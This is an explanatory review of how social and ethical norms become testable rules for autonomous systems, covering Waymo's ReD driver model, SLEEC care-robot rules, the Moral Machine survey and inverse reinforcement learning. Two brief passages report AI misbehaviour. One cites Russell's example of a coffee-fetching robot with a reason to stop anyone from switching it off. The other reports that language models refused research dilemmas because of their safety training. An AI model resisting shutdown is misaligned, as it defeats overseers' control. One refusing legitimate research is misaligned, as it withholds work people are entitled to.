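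The company's claim that ReD can model how a competent driver avoids conflicts in the first place is only partly supported. For now, the model is a better guide to the last few seconds before a possible crash than to the driving that leads up to them. It includes a preference for a safe following distance, and an earlier model it builds on dealt with driving past obstructions that hide the road. But in all three published scenarios, another car creates the danger and then does not respond to the simulated driver. Real drivers often avoid a conflict by negotiating, as when one slows down and the other sees this and goes. Schumann and colleagues list the lack of such interaction among the model's limitations. They also expect its way of making predictions to cause problems on more complex roads, before a conflict has begun.

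### The licence and outside checks

Waymo and Delft have released the research code under a non-commercial licence. It permits research, teaching, personal experiments and scientific publication, including using the model as a benchmark in academic or applied research papers. A rival company would probably need separate permission to use the code to approve its own taxis. Outsiders can rerun the published scenarios but can't repeat Waymo's safety tests without its scenario library and simulator.

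Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who created active inference, praised the model warmly in Waymo's announcement. He is well placed to judge whether it applies his theory properly, but he has a stake in the theory, and his comments don't address whether the model would make a good safety standard. The Leeds experiment was not independent either, since two of its five authors worked at Waymo. The Guelph data are more independent, because that team published its experiment in 2020 and none of its members was an author of the ReD paper.

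Running ReD on the near-crashes that Olleja and colleagues used to test the UN models would be a stricter check, because those events happened on real roads instead of in simulators and Waymo did not choose them. The licence appears to allow anyone to run this test and publish the result.

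## Turning social and ethical norms into rules for a care robot

Waymo's researchers coded the traffic norms in their simulated driver by hand, but they could take them from the rules of the road. A robot that helps someone at home has no such rules to follow. Most people would agree that it should respect the person's privacy and get help in an emergency, but an engineer can't test for either until somebody decides what the robot should do, in which situations and how quickly.

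Researchers at the University of York, with partners in Canada, have developed a method for making these decisions. It covers social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms and produces *normative requirements*, which are engineering requirements derived from them. Lawyers, ethicists, sociologists, users and engineers write these requirements together in a restricted form of English that software can check.

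Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, divide the method into five stages and work through them on ALMI, a prototype mobile robot with an arm, intended to help someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The developers list what the robot can do, draw up rules with the other participants, check the rules for conflicts, build the robot, and verify that it obeys the rules. If they get stuck at any stage and going back to an earlier one doesn't help, they cancel the project. Calinescu and colleagues consider cancellation a good outcome because it keeps a robot that could violate people's norms out of their homes.

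### From a principle to a rule

The ALMI team chose two tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. The robot helps its user cook a simple pasta dish and calls for help if the user falls or there is a fire. The list of capabilities for these tasks includes events, such as a smoke alarm going off, and measures the robot can check when needed, such as whether the user is busy. Some capabilities raise ethical questions. For example, a camera that detects falls also films visitors. Ethical principles can also require new capabilities. The team added a way to detect whether the user assents to a call for help, so that the robot can recognise and respect a refusal.

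For the second stage, Calinescu and colleagues suggest a procedure from Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022). *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* illustrates it with a robot that helps people dress. Participants start from broad principles such as autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm, which they take from moral philosophy, law, professional codes and custom. For each principle they choose a *proxy*, something concrete that the robot can detect or do. ALMI's proxy for autonomy is the user's assent, which the robot detects by voice recognition. Participants then write simple rules, discuss what could go wrong with each, and add exceptions until nobody raises a new concern.

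Much can get lost when a proxy replaces a principle. For example, a user might say yes to the robot because she is confused, or no because she doesn't want to be a nuisance. Townsend and colleagues accept that a set of privacy rules covers only certain features of privacy. Their procedure also relies on discussion instead of experiments or mass surveys of moral preference, so the rules depend heavily on who takes part.

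Calinescu and colleagues give three sample rules for ALMI:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser within 10 minutes | userOccupied, then RemindLater |
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | not humanAssents, then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes |

Under R3, the robot must call for help within four minutes of a fall. If the user doesn't assent, it must not call during those four minutes. These rules come much closer to NASA's idea of a requirement than Atkinson's sentence about disclosing harmful dispositions, because a tester with a stopwatch can check them.

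### What "unless" means

Rules can have several exceptions. In Townsend and colleagues' example, the robot opens the curtains when the user asks. But if she is undressed, it keeps them closed and explains why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

Many people would take "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" as a ban on opening them for an undressed user. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, argue that the sentence only suggests this. Strictly, "A unless B" means that A holds if B is false, and it leaves open what happens if B is true. The words "in which case" have to settle that. The curtain rule then splits into three statements about a user who has asked for open curtains:

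- dressed → open
- undressed and not highly distressed → keep closed and explain
- undressed and highly distressed → open

The order of the exceptions matters because the later one overrides the earlier one. If the participants swapped them, the curtains would stay closed for a user who was both undressed and highly distressed.

### The smoke alarm and the refusal

The third stage is to check the rules for faults. Even the three sample rules contain two faults. The first appears when a user falls and refuses help, and a smoke alarm then goes off. R2 requires a call within two minutes of the alarm, but R3 forbids one until four minutes after the fall.

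If the alarm sounds t minutes after the fall and the ban lasts B minutes, the robot can't obey both rules when

t + 2 < B

With the four-minute ban, this conflict occurs if the alarm sounds in the first two minutes. If it sounds later, the ban ends before the deadline for the call. Calinescu and colleagues, however, say the conflict occurs if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. They also treat the ban as lasting three minutes, although the printed rule has four. A three-minute ban would cause a conflict only if the alarm sounded in the first minute.

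They suggest shortening the ban to one minute:

| Alarm sounds after the fall | Latest time for the call | With a 4-minute ban | With a 1-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 min | 2.5 min | Conflict | Robot can call from 1 min |
| 1.5 min | 3.5 min | Conflict | Robot can call at once |
| 3 min | 5 min | Robot can call from 4 min | Robot can call at once |

A smaller problem remains if the alarm comes first. Suppose the robot waits 90 seconds after the alarm, and the user then falls and refuses help. The robot has 30 seconds left to call but is not allowed to for another minute. Engineers can avoid this by making the robot call as soon as the alarm sounds.

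### The person who cannot answer

The second fault concerns an unconscious user. She hasn't assented, so under R3 the robot has to treat her silence as a refusal. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the robot could never call help for her. With the printed timings, it could call after four minutes, but nothing would require it to.

Their repair adds a measure called userResponsive, so that the ban applies only to someone who is responsive and does not assent. The robot then needs a way to tell whether a person is responsive. It might ask "Are you okay?" and use its camera and microphone to check for a reply. The repaired rule, R3', combines both changes:

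| When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|
| HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | not humanAssents and userResponsive, then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute |

This repair relies on another proxy. The robot may count a deaf user who doesn't hear the question as unresponsive and call for help she would have refused. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If a dazed user groans and the robot counts that as a reply, the rule forbids a call for a minute and never requires one afterwards.

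### A repair that is also a moral choice

Suppose a woman slips in her kitchen, sits on the floor and tells the robot not to call anyone. Under the original rule, the robot has to respect her refusal for four minutes, but the repaired rule, R3', allows it to call for help after one minute, even if she is still refusing. R3' doesn't require the call, so whether the robot makes it depends on the rest of its software.

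The developers could have resolved the conflict with the smoke alarm without shortening the ban to one minute. A 90-second ban would also have resolved it for an alarm that follows a fall. Or they could have kept the four-minute ban and added an exception for smoke, without affecting the woman's refusal when there was no fire. Shortening the ban changes what the robot may do after every fall that a conscious user wants to handle herself, and few of those falls will involve smoke.

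There is a reasonable case for the shorter ban, since the user has a cognitive impairment and may have hit her head. But that case concerns how much weight to give a vulnerable person's refusal, and has little to do with smoke alarms. Calinescu and colleagues want developers to resolve faults with the people who wrote the rules, and they offer the one-minute ban as only one possible repair. The danger is that an engineer sees a software conflict and changes a 4 to a 1, with no reason to think anyone else should be consulted.

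### What the checking tools can detect

SLEEC-TK, one of two tools that check the rules, translates them into a timed process algebra, a mathematical notation for sequences of events and when they happen. It searches for pairs of rules that no robot could always obey together, and for pairs in which obeying one rule always means obeying the other. It finds the conflict between R2 and R3.

Checking rules two at a time can miss a conflict among three. Suppose one rule requires a call within four minutes of a fall, another forbids calls for the first two minutes, and a third forbids them for the next three minutes. A robot can obey any two of these but not all three.

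The second tool, which Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) describe in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, translates the whole set of rules into logic and checks them together. Besides conflicts and redundant rules, it can detect a set of rules that is too weak to prevent a listed harm, or so strict that the robot can't do something it is meant to do. It detects the problem with the unconscious user because calling for help in that situation is one of the robot's purposes. People have to list the harms and purposes, and the tool can't detect a harm nobody has listed.

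Neither tool can determine whether a refusal should last one minute or four. Both versions can belong to a consistent set of rules.

### Building the robot and checking the design

In the fourth stage, engineers connect each term in the rules to something in the robot, such as the output of a fall detector. They train the robot on examples of obeying and breaking the rules, and add guardrails, separate software that monitors the robot and blocks forbidden actions.

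A correction to a rule can be lost at this stage. Calinescu and colleagues describe a guardrail for R3' that blocks a call after a fall unless the user assents or something more urgent happens, such as a smoke alarm. This leaves out the one-minute limit and the check for responsiveness. The wording may just be loose, but a programmer who followed it would build a robot that again fails to call for help when its user is unconscious.

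The fifth stage is to verify that the design obeys the rules. Engineers draw a model of the robot's software in a notation called RoboChart, and a tool searches the model for a sequence of events that breaks a rule. Calinescu and colleagues imagine a team that accidentally designs the robot to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The tool produces a counterexample in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot abandons the ingredients three minutes after the fall. Two minutes later the user assents and the robot calls for help, which is one minute too late.

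This kind of search can find combinations of events that testers might never try. But it checks only the model, starting when the robot registers a fall. If the fall detector misses someone lying behind the sofa, the robot breaks no rule by doing nothing. Tools can generate the robot's code from a verified model, which reduces the risk of programming mistakes but doesn't improve the fall detector.

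### Enforcing rules while the robot runs

In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a version of the guardrail as a separate program. It receives information from the robot's sensors, identifies which rules apply, and makes the robot take the required action, overriding any action the robot had planned. Their example robot works in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes and is subject to nine rules about exercise, meals and privacy.

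They tested the program on 750 random combinations of conditions, and it chose the correct action every time. It took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104, which is negligible when the rules' time limits are in minutes. The time rises steeply with the number of rules, but it was still short for a set about as large as the biggest they found in the literature, which had 39 rules for a car.

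"Correct" here means that the action matched the rules, and one of the mealtime rules shows why this may not be enough. If a patient isn't ready to eat, the robot reminds her, or gently wakes her if she is asleep. If she is in REM sleep, it lets her sleep and informs a nurse, unless she is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), in which case it alerts the nurse to that risk. The program checks each exception only if all the earlier ones apply, so the robot alerts the nurse to the risk of hypoglycaemia only when the patient is in REM sleep. If she is awake and at risk, this rule only has the robot remind her to eat.

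Calinescu and colleagues seem to read exceptions differently, with the last one that applies determining the outcome whether or not the earlier ones apply. On that reading, the robot would alert the nurse in both cases. A doctor who approved the rule in English could easily have had either reading in mind. The 750 tests could not expose the problem, because De Sanctis and colleagues worked out the expected answers using the same reading as the program. They do recognise the limitation in a similar rule about exercise, and say the robot's ordinary software should deal with severe physical problems.

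The tests also didn't cover the robot's sensing, because the researchers fed the conditions directly into the system. They used a small wheeled robot instead of a care robot. In a separate demonstration, a humanoid robot called ARI followed one of the nine rules, but without time limits, which the team had not yet implemented on it. All three ALMI rules have time limits.

Four experts reviewed the nine rules and suggested improvements, including a new rule for patients who complain of being tired. All four had published research on SLEEC and worked in areas related to computer science. A nurse might have been more likely to ask about the patient who is awake with low blood sugar.

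### How distressed is "highly distressed"?

The curtain rule depends on two conditions, "undressed" and "highly distressed", that are matters of degree. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) handle them with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. They also replace "unless" with a chain of "if" and "else", because they think the word causes logical errors.

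In their example, the user gives each type of clothing a score for how dressed it makes her feel, and sets a threshold of 0.8. A top scores 0.4 and trousers score 0.5, so together they pass with 0.9. One sock and a hat together score 0.23, so the robot counts her as undressed.

For distress, the robot uses her age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. Each combination of readings, such as "old, high, high, high", points to low, medium or high distress, with values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Her actual readings usually fit several combinations to some extent, so the robot takes a weighted average:

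distress = Σ(fit × value) / Σ(fit)

If she is undressed and asks for open curtains, the robot opens them when the result is above 0.6. Suppose her readings fit medium distress with a weight of 0.6 and high distress with 0.4. The result is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62, so the robot opens the curtains. Assadi and Inverardi chose 0.6 as the point above which high distress dominates, but these readings fit medium distress better.

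The scores make the vague words usable and let each user define "dressed" for herself. The robot still needs a sharp cutoff, so it keeps the curtains closed at 0.59 and opens them at 0.61. The bigger weakness is construct validity, or whether the distress score measures distress. A fever raises temperature and heart rate whether or not the person is upset, and somebody can be miserable with normal blood pressure. A psychologist could test how well the score matches people's distress, but Assadi and Inverardi illustrate their method with a single example and do not test it with people.

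### Evidence from people who have used the method

The best evidence for the method is that it finds faults in rules written by people from different professions. Feng, Marsso and Getir Yaman, in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, report 62 issues in systems that include care robots, drones that look for tree disease, and factory robots. Kolyakov and colleagues described what a system could do to eight people and asked them to write rules for it. Two were engineers, and the others included a doctor, a lawyer, a psychologist and an ethicist. They wrote 233 rules, and the checks found 40 issues, about one for every six rules.

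The participants could write the rules, but they did not find it easy. The tool gave no help with typing errors or undefined terms, so they often had to guess what was wrong. Its explanations of conflicts also included a lot of irrelevant information. Kolyakov and colleagues improved the tool in both respects and compared the old and new versions with four people. All four were faster with the new version, and the average time to understand and resolve a conflict fell by about two fifths.

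That comparison is weak because each person used the two versions on different systems. On the ALMI rules, the doctor resolved the conflict faster with the old version than the philosopher and the software engineer did with the new one. With four participants, differences between people and between systems could explain much of the result.

Kolyakov and colleagues say earlier work showed that the tool's components were effective and usable in nine case studies. The tools' developers ran these evaluations, which measure whether people can write and repair rules. They don't show that people who live with a robot are safer or feel more respected because its designers used the method. Calinescu and colleagues call an approach like theirs the only way to make a robot act as a moral person would, but report no comparison with robots designed in other ways.

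None of these papers names a deployed product that uses SLEEC rules. ALMI is a prototype, Townsend and colleagues call their procedure a "proof of concept", and De Sanctis and colleagues use the same phrase for their demonstration on ARI.

### Conflicting values, missing rules and changing norms

The method assumes that participants can agree on rules well enough to write them down. Townsend and colleagues doubt that discussion will always produce such agreement, and say it may reveal deeper disagreement than people expected. They think a fair process can still make the result legitimate, and that where agreement is impossible, participants should decide how to proceed without it. They also think that giving the question to a machine would not settle it, because people would then argue about whether the machine had any right to decide.

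Some conflicts between norms are easier to manage when stakeholders add detail. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues consider a robot that has to choose between respecting a patient's autonomy and preventing harm when medication is due. They map the decision with stakeholders and make the robot's action depend partly on how urgent the medicine is. This separates cases that a single rule about refusals would treat alike, but somebody still has to decide how urgent a medicine must be before the robot overrides the patient.

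It is also hard to know when a set of rules is complete. Townsend and colleagues' procedure ends when nobody has any further concerns, but someone who would have had one may not have been consulted. Calinescu and colleagues ask for formal criteria for when to stop, but also quote Alan Turing's view that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. De Sanctis and colleagues count a robot as behaving ethically when none of its rules requires action, but only on the assumption that the rules are complete.

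The repaired ALMI rule has a gap of this kind. Suppose a user falls, refuses help, and loses consciousness two minutes later. If the robot checks her responsiveness only when it first detects the fall, it still treats her as having refused help. It may call for help, but no rule requires it to. Neither checking tool would report this unless someone had anticipated the situation and added it to a list.

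Norms can also change after the robot arrives. Calinescu and colleagues point out that a robot senses and decides in fractions of a second, while a person's consent may last for days or weeks, so the developers have to decide how often the robot should ask again. A user's preferences may be unknown until she has lived with the robot for a while. After several unwanted visits from the emergency services, she may want her refusal to last much longer than a minute, while her daughter may want the robot to ignore it. With De Sanctis and colleagues' software, an operator could load a new rule without stopping the robot. Someone would first have to decide whose wishes count, and the developers would have to check the new set of rules for conflicts and verify the design again.

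## The Moral Machine survey and why its results were not built into cars

Small groups of stakeholders negotiated the care robot's rules. In 2016, researchers at MIT and elsewhere instead asked anyone with an internet connection how a self-driving car should choose between victims. Their website, the Moral Machine, showed visitors a car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

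*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million of these decisions, made by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The team came from a media laboratory, a school of economics, and departments of psychology and human evolutionary biology.

### From clicks to preferences

Each session had 13 dilemmas, one of them completely random. The other 12 compared victims by age, gender, fitness, social status, number, and whether they were people or pets, with two dilemmas for each feature. The website also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas.

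This variation let the team estimate the effect of each feature separately. For age, they took the probability that visitors spared the young characters, subtracted the probability that they spared the elderly ones, and averaged over everything else in the scenes. The result was 0.49. One group always survives, so if p is the share of choices that spared the young,

p − (1 − p) = 0.49

and p is about 0.75. Visitors spared the young group roughly three times out of four.

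This figure measures how often people chose to spare the young, not how much more they valued them. If everyone thought a child's life was only slightly more important than a pensioner's, they would all spare the child and the figure would be 1. An engineer therefore can't use it to work out how much more weight to give a child's life than a pensioner's.

The three strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also favoured people who crossed legally, people of higher status, fit people and women. They had weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course.

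The team sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their preferences. The preference for sparing the young was strongest in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and France, weaker in the Western cluster, and much weaker still in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Respondents in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing people over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women. Respondents from countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and those from more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more.

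### Who answered

Visitors chose to take part, many of them presumably after seeing the site shared online. Most were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties, and only 27 per cent of those who gave their details were women. The survey missed people without internet access and under-represented the old, who would lose most under a rule that spares the young. Some countries had barely a hundred respondents.

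Awad and colleagues reweighted their American respondents to match Census Bureau figures for age, sex, income and education. This left the direction and order of almost all the preferences unchanged. Reweighting can't correct for differences between people who seek out the Moral Machine website and people of the same age and income who don't. The team acknowledged that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word, but argued that representative samples would have been nearly impossible to obtain for nine features in so many countries.

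### The German rules

Germany already had official ethical rules for automated driving when the survey results came out. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the transport minister had appointed, published the 20 rules in June 2017. A former constitutional court judge chaired the commission, and its fourteen members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen.

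| Choice | Moral Machine visitors | German rules |
|---|---|---|
| People or animals | Strongly favoured people | People come first |
| More or fewer people | Strongly favoured saving more | General programming to reduce injuries "may be justifiable", but nobody may offset victims against one another |
| Young or old | Strongly favoured the young | Forbidden as a ground for choosing |
| Women or men, fit or unfit, high or low status | Favoured women, the fit and people of high status | Forbidden as grounds for choosing |
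| Pedestrians or passengers | Weakly favoured pedestrians | People who create the risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved |
| Legal or illegal crossing | Moderately favoured legal crossing | No specific rule |

The commission drew on a 2006 constitutional court judgment on the Aviation Security Act, which would have allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because doing so treats them as mere instruments.

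### Why a popular rule can be impermissible

The commission's reasoning about the number of victims shows how a preference can differ from a permissible rule. It thought a car could be programmed to minimise that number if this reduced every road user's risk equally. Nobody knows in advance who will be hit, so the rule is in the interest even of the people it later harms. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination.

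Suppose there are 100 crashes in which a car must hit either one person or a group of three. If it chooses at random, it kills 200 people on average. If it always hits the lone person, it kills 100. If everyone is equally likely to be in any of the four positions, the second rule cuts each person's chance of dying in such a crash from one half to one quarter.

Now suppose that in each of the 100 crashes, the car must hit either a child or a pensioner. Choosing at random kills about 50 of each. A rule that spares the young kills 100 pensioners, so the total number of deaths is the same but pensioners bear all the risk. Most survey respondents might favour this rule, but a pensioner concerned for her own safety would have no reason to accept it.

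A defender of the age rule could reply that everyone is young before they are old, so over a lifetime each person is first favored by the rule and later disadvantaged by it. That is a serious argument, but someone who is already 80 when the rule starts would get only the disadvantage. The rule about numbers also has a weakness, because people are not equally likely to be in the larger group. Motorcyclists usually ride alone and bus passengers don't, so a car that always spares the larger group would shift risk onto motorcyclists. The commission did not agree on every question about numbers and asked for further study.

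### Would a car know whom it was choosing between?

An engineer who built the survey's results into a car would have to assume that the car sometimes faces choices like those in the survey and knows the facts. In the Moral Machine, the car always identified each character correctly and the outcomes were certain. Awad and colleagues called this technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. The German commission likewise said that the information needed to compare harms reliably was not yet available. Uber's test car never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, and estimating her age would have been harder.

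Awad and colleagues replied that nobody knows how often dilemmas occur, since drivers who die can't report them and survivors may not have noticed them. They argued that society should agree beforehand on how to resolve these dilemmas, however rare they are. They added that cars will also have to distribute risk in ordinary traffic, where harm is possible but not certain.

Their point about ordinary traffic is the stronger one, but the survey didn't cover ordinary traffic. Someone who would spare a child over a pensioner when whoever is hit is certain to die may have no view on whether a 2 per cent risk to the child outweighs a 5 per cent risk to the pensioner. Other surveys made the outcome uncertain. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports that participants preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this led to the best result.

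### The missing option

Visitors to the Moral Machine couldn't ask the car to ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what difference this made in a study of about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly gave some people two options, such as saving men or saving women, and gave others a third, to treat both equally. When people had only two options, 87.7 per cent saved women, but when they had the third, 97.9 per cent chose equal treatment.

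Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out in their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when choosing. If millions had done so, the measured preference would have been close to zero. They also objected that Bigman and Gray's first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not, although a car that treats people equally still kills someone. When Bigman and Gray described the third option in a second study as deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

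The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data. After making 13 forced choices, 585,531 visitors had used sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Equality was the most common answer for gender, fitness and social status, although the same visitors' earlier choices had favoured high-status characters. Most still wanted the car to favour the young. The earlier choices may have influenced these answers, and so may the sliders' starting positions, which were estimates of each visitor's own preferences.

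In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that the rule "treat equally" does not determine what a car should do. If a car is heading for a woman and can only swerve into a man, ignoring their gender removes one reason for choosing but doesn't settle the choice. The car could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate from one crash to the next. All three are impartial, but staying on course always kills the woman, while a random choice gives each person an even chance.

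They offered 102 people these rules alongside the option of choosing a victim by age, gender or status. Staying on course was the most popular rule. People picked it over choosing a victim 76 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for a random choice and 61 per cent for alternation. Its obvious flaw is that a car about to hit a mother and child would kill both, even if it could save either one by swerving.

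Age was the exception again. Across the three studies that offered an impartial option, its support on age fell as the wording became more concrete:

| Impartial option | Share who chose it over saving the young or the old |
|---|---|
| Treat both equally | 77% |
| Decide who dies without considering personal features | 61% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 41% |

The samples differ, so wording may not explain the whole fall. Every method that let people choose equal treatment found that most wanted it for gender and status, so there is little reason to build the Moral Machine's results on those features into any system. On age, public preference does seem to conflict with the German rule.

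### Does a majority make a rule right?

Even a perfect survey of a whole population would show only what people prefer. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the website had made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians. The results might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that cars should be built with one. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, objected that some of the public's choices were unethical, such as putting dogs before criminals.

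People's preferences also depend on whether they imagine themselves in the car. The same article describes earlier studies by three of the Moral Machine researchers, in which nearly 2,000 people said a car should give equal weight to passengers and pedestrians but would rather buy one that favoured its passengers.

As *The Relativistic Car* explains, a moral relativist can hold that an action is right in one culture and wrong in another because the cultures' dominant beliefs differ. A universalist thinks that at least one of the cultures is mistaken. The differences between the three clusters of countries are therefore a reason to program cars differently in Japan and France only if relativism, or some separate argument for respecting local opinion, is correct.

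Awad and colleagues wrote that public preferences should not necessarily be the main arbiter of policy. They defended the survey on practical grounds, arguing that people won't buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant, and that a government that gives children no special status should expect a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child. That may be true, but it only gives the government a reason to explain its rule and doesn't show that the rule should change.

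Some researchers want to use survey results as one input among several. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a "hybrid" method that combines ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgement. Experts could then discard preferences that come from prejudice, although someone would have to choose the experts.

### What regulators and developers did instead

Engineers could have written the survey's results as a requirement. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* describes converting the survey's preferences into comparative costs as a first step towards a decision model. A rule such as "if a collision is unavoidable, the car shall hit the older person" is precise enough to test with dummies and would pass NASA's checklist, but it would break the German rules.

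No carmaker is known to have adopted such a rule. In August 2017 the German government adopted an action plan to implement the commission's rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. In 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to cover vehicles that drive themselves in approved areas. Under the amended law, their accident-avoidance systems must give human life the highest priority. If the systems can't avoid endangering one person or another, they must not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

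The commission focused mostly on preventing dilemmas. Its fifth rule calls for cars that drive defensively, anticipate danger and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Driving this way also affects who bears the risk, because a car that gives a cyclist more room may have to drive closer to oncoming traffic. But an engineer can turn the rule into a minimum passing distance without deciding whose life matters more. Waymo's collision tests, which are stricter for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, don't require the software to select a victim either.

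### Putting the dilemmas to language models

Since 2023, researchers have given the Moral Machine's dilemmas to language models. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on up to 10,000 dilemmas each. He calculated nine preferences for every model, in the same way as for people, and measured the distance D between a model's nine figures and those of the human visitors. It shrank as the model's size S grew:

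D ∝ S^−0.10

A model ten times as large was about 21 per cent closer to the human figures. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size explained only half of the variation, and the sizes of the commercial models were estimates.

Takemoto treats a smaller distance from the human figures as better moral judgement and suggests that designers could use it when choosing models for safety-critical work. This treats people's preferences as rules for machines, a step the German commission rejected. A model that ignored age, as the commission requires, would be at least 0.49 away from the human figures even if it matched them on everything else, so obeying the rule would worsen its score. The human figures also come from the forced choices, so they include the preference for sparing high-status people that visitors rejected when they used sliders.

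The forced choice also causes problems in studies with AI models. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models often refused to answer such dilemmas in initial tests because of their safety training. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) studies groups that discuss a driving dilemma with an AI teammate. In response to criticism of the original design, it added an option to treat all lives equally.

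*SimBench* (2025) uses the data more modestly. It tells a model to answer as a user of the Moral Machine website and tests how well the model simulates the choices of people from a given country. A high score means that the model predicts what people chose and does not imply that a car should do the same.

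## Robots that learn goals from human behaviour

Visitors to the Moral Machine told researchers what they preferred by clicking. A robot can also infer what someone wants from how they behave around it, so an engineer doesn't have to write the goal down. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee across a desk, and its user wants it to keep clear of her laptop. She can teach it this by guiding the arm along a good path (a demonstration), pushing it away from the laptop as it moves (a correction), or watching two paths and picking the better one (a comparison). Developers of language models also use comparisons, and the people who judge the answers make errors too.

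The robot usually starts with a list of *features*, such as the mug's height, its tilt and its distance from the laptop. The user's goal is then a set of weights for how much each feature matters to her. Estimating these weights from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and it relies on Bayes' rule:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

The middle term is the probability that a person with a given goal would behave as this person did. To calculate it, the robot needs a *human model*, a set of assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects what they want. If the model assumes that the person never makes mistakes, the robot will conclude from one careless swing over the laptop that she doesn't care about it. If the model assumes that she acts at random, the robot can't learn anything about her goals from what she does.

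### How much one choice reveals

The most common human model falls between these extremes. It assumes that people usually pick the better option and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The probability of an action *a* rises exponentially with its value V(a):

P(a) = e^(βV(a)) / (sum of e^(βV) over all the options)

The number β is the assumed level of rationality. It is zero for a person who acts at random and infinite for one who always chooses the best action.

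Suppose the user can guide the arm either over the laptop or round it. Going round is worth one point more to her if she wants to protect the laptop, and going over is worth one point more if she is in a hurry. The robot initially assigns equal probability to the two goals, and she guides the arm round.

| | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of going round if she wants to protect the laptop | 73% | 99.3% |
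| Chance of going round if she is in a hurry | 27% | 0.7% |
| Robot's new probability that she wants to protect the laptop | 73% | 99.3% |

With β at 1, she would have to go round five times in a row before the robot was as confident as it would be after one such choice with β at 5. If she went round only because her elbow was in the way, the robot with β at 5 would be almost certain of something false. Engineers typically fix β in advance, so they decide how strongly the robot weighs each action as evidence of what a person wants.

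### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used this robot-learning method to define an alignment problem. The four Berkeley researchers were concerned with household robots and self-driving cars, and also with the long-term risk from powerful systems that have the wrong objective. One of them, Stuart Russell, gave the example of a coffee-fetching robot that has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

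Researchers saw two flaws in a robot that simply watches people and adopts their goals. First, a robot that watches someone in the morning may learn that she wants coffee, but it should want her to have coffee rather than want some itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently is not teaching well, because she never shows the robot where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot boils dry.

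Their alternative is a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the human's goal, but only the human knows that goal. This gives the human a reason to teach the goal and the robot a reason to learn it.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a person does better by teaching a robot than by maximising the value of her own work. She makes two office supplies while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she maximises the value of her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot learns that she prefers paperclips but not by how much, so it makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.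 She loses 0.04 on her own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

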